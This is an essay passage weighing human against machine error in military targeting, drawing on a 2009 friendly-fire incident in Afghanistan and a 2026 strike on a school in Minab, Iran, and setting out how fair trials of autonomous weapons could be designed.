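Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, about a quarter of American combat deaths. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes such a mistake from the point of view of the officer who made it.

In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

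Tiredness and danger may have contributed, as Heller would expect, but Ramos emphasises that all the information supported the same wrong conclusion. A machine given only those reports might well have made the same mistake, perhaps with a very high confidence score. To avoid it, the machine would have needed information that contradicted the reports, such as the position of every friendly soldier. Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants such software to inform the officer, who would still make the decision.

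### The school in Minab

A weapon can hit what its users aimed at and still kill the wrong people, as the Tomahawk strike on a school in Minab, Iran, showed in February 2026. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejects the mission's findings and has not formally accepted responsibility.

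The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but Iran had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade earlier. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) cites an American official who said an analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before. That finding did not reach the people who prepared the targets. A former Pentagon official told the agency that the list of protected sites was known to be out of date and that staff cuts had stopped updates to it.

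A more accurate missile would not have prevented the school strike in Iran, because the error was in the choice of target, but more recent images might have. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who did not compare old pictures with new ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Software can compare thousands of pictures without tiring. Supporters of AI can fairly point out that a program that flagged such changes might have saved the children, if it had current images and somebody acted on the warning.

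The part that AI did play is only partly established:

- **The campaign:** Senior American officials have said that the military used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports.
- **The language model:** The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting the school.
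- **The cause:** Semafor's sources blamed people and not AI in March. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried its account.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If staff accepted a machine's output without checking how old its data were, both the people and their use of AI were at fault. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that targeting platforms let planners choose their data and can flag old records, so using old map data, if confirmed, was a preventable failure. None of these accounts establishes that a machine proposed this building as a target, or that the building would not have been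 attacked without AI. The Pentagon's report could settle both points, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

Published death tolls range from 155 to more than 175, mostly because rescuers could not at first identify many of the bodies.

| Source | Toll | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | An early total, before investigators had finished identifying the dead |
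| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 155 people and a six-month foetus |
| Iran's state broadcaster, 28 April | 155 | The same groups of people, without the foetus |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, with the early total as the upper limit |

Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) lists the broadcaster's figures, which add up to the prosecutor's total once the foetus is included. The UN mission counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, 22 of them in another town, which also implies 156. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, probably has the best-documented minimum. It checked names against independent sources and counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Many accounts still repeat a figure of 168, which is better treated as an upper limit.

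### What a fair comparison needs

The *Vincennes* and Minab cases involved people working with machines, so a test that only compared people with machines would leave out the most common arrangement. A fair trial should compare a person, a machine, and a person assisted by the machine, using the same scenes, information, time limits and rules of engagement. The scenes should contain realistic numbers of civilians, because the proportion of civilians affects how many attacks are wrong. The people tested should be as tired as soldiers doing the real task.

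Giving an officer and an autonomous weapon the same information can make a trial unfair. If both get only a photograph, the trial understates the ability of an officer who could normally radio another unit, or of a weapon that would normally have a heat sensor. One solution is to run the trial twice, once with identical images and once with everything each would have in the field. The first trial measures skill at reading a scene, and the second is closer to what a commander needs to know.

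Testers also have to count missed targets, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrong attacks. Similarly, a cautious soldier may look better than a bold one because he fires less often. Testers could compare how many wrong attacks machines and people make when both attack the same share of lawful targets, say 80%. Where that is impossible, they should report both wrong attacks and missed targets.

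The error rate of a person assisted by a machine is hard to predict from the error rates of each alone. Suppose a person alone would wrongly attack ten of 100 civilian lorries, a machine alone would wrongly attack five, and a team of the two attacks only when both agree. If their errors are unrelated, the team will wrongly attack about one lorry in 200. If the person simply approves whatever the machine proposes, through automation bias or lack of time, the team will wrongly attack five in 100, no better than the machine alone. The same could happen if both rely on one outdated map. Requiring agreement also makes the team miss more real targets. If each alone would correctly attack 90 of 100 tanks, a team with unrelated errors will attack only 81.

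Such a trial is feasible when mistakes are common. To distinguish a 5% rate of wrong attacks from a 10% rate, testers would need roughly 340 attacks each from people and machines. They would need about 3,700 each if the rates were 0.5% and 1%.

The best-known public comparisons do not meet this standard. The Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, in which human analysts did better than Maven, cover identifying objects, not deciding whether to attack them, and include no figure for analysts who used Maven. The West Point experiment on automation bias also tested only identification, and it did not score a real machine working alone. It is not clear that any published study has tested people alone, machines alone and people using machines on the same realistic attack decisions. Armies may have run such trials in secret, so a legislator should ask to see one before accepting that a weapon makes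 fewer mistakes than people do.

### How a lower error rate can produce more mistakes

A machine that makes fewer mistakes per strike than people in a fair test could still increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes with a 10% error rate, or ten mistakes. It then buys a system with a 5% error rate and, because finding targets is now faster and cheaper, makes 300 strikes, 15 of them mistaken. Halving the error rate reduces the total only if the number of strikes less than doubles. With a 2% error rate, the army would reach the original ten mistakes at 500 strikes.

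Supporters can answer that the extra strikes also hit more lawful targets, 285 compared with 90 before. If the army had to destroy all 285 in any case, the old method would have needed about 317 strikes and made about 32 mistakes, so the new system would have spared civilians. This argument depends on whether the army would have attacked those targets without the new system. An army that starts striking minor targets because it can now find them causes harm it would not have caused before.

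More strikes can also raise the error rate. If officers have ten hours to check 100 targets, they can spend six minutes on each. With 300 targets, they have two minutes each and are less likely to notice that a building has become a school. The war in Iran suggests this is a practical concern. The Associated Press cites an Airwars analysis that found more sites were targeted in the war's opening days than at the start of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. This does not prove that AI increased the number, since a government may have wanted a larger campaign.

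Heller recognises that a version of the problem applies to whole wars. He thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. He adds that a promise of fewer civilian deaths could have the same effect. But he sees this as an objection to modern warfare more than to autonomous weapons, because most weapons developed in the past century have made war easier in the same way.

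### Whether machines can supply judgement in close combat

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He argues that they cannot replace people in close combat on the ground, however much data and computing power they have. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers judge what such people intend from their behaviour and the context. Ramos says a computer only compares pixels with patterns it has learned, which he does not consider judgment.

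Explaining how a program works does not show how often it will be wrong. The child's safety depends on whether the weapon fires, and testers can measure that without settling whether the program understands anything. People also misjudge intentions, as Ramos did on the ridge despite having excellent troops and several sources of information. If people get a task wrong often enough, a machine could make fewer mistakes at it without judging as they do.

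The answer also depends on the task. Telling washing from a rifle is mostly recognition, and models are likely to keep improving at it. Working out why the child is crouching takes knowledge of what happened earlier, what is normal on that street and what people nearby are doing. Current models can describe much of this in words, which would have seemed remote a few years ago, so it is risky to predict that machines will never manage it. But general-purpose models were still marking surrendering soldiers as targets in November 2026. Ramos's conclusion is therefore sound for weapons an army might send into a street today, though he has not shown that the limit is permanent.

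Under Wood's rule of firing only at people who are aiming a weapon, a machine would not have to make some of these judgements, but its freedom to wait is less useful when soldiers are nearby. A robot guarding Ramos's platoon could have held its fire until it recognised the figures on the ridge as Rangers. If they had been enemy fighters, the men beside it could have been killed while it waited. Commanders would have to decide how much risk their own soldiers should accept to avoid shooting the wrong people, and set the robot's rules to match.
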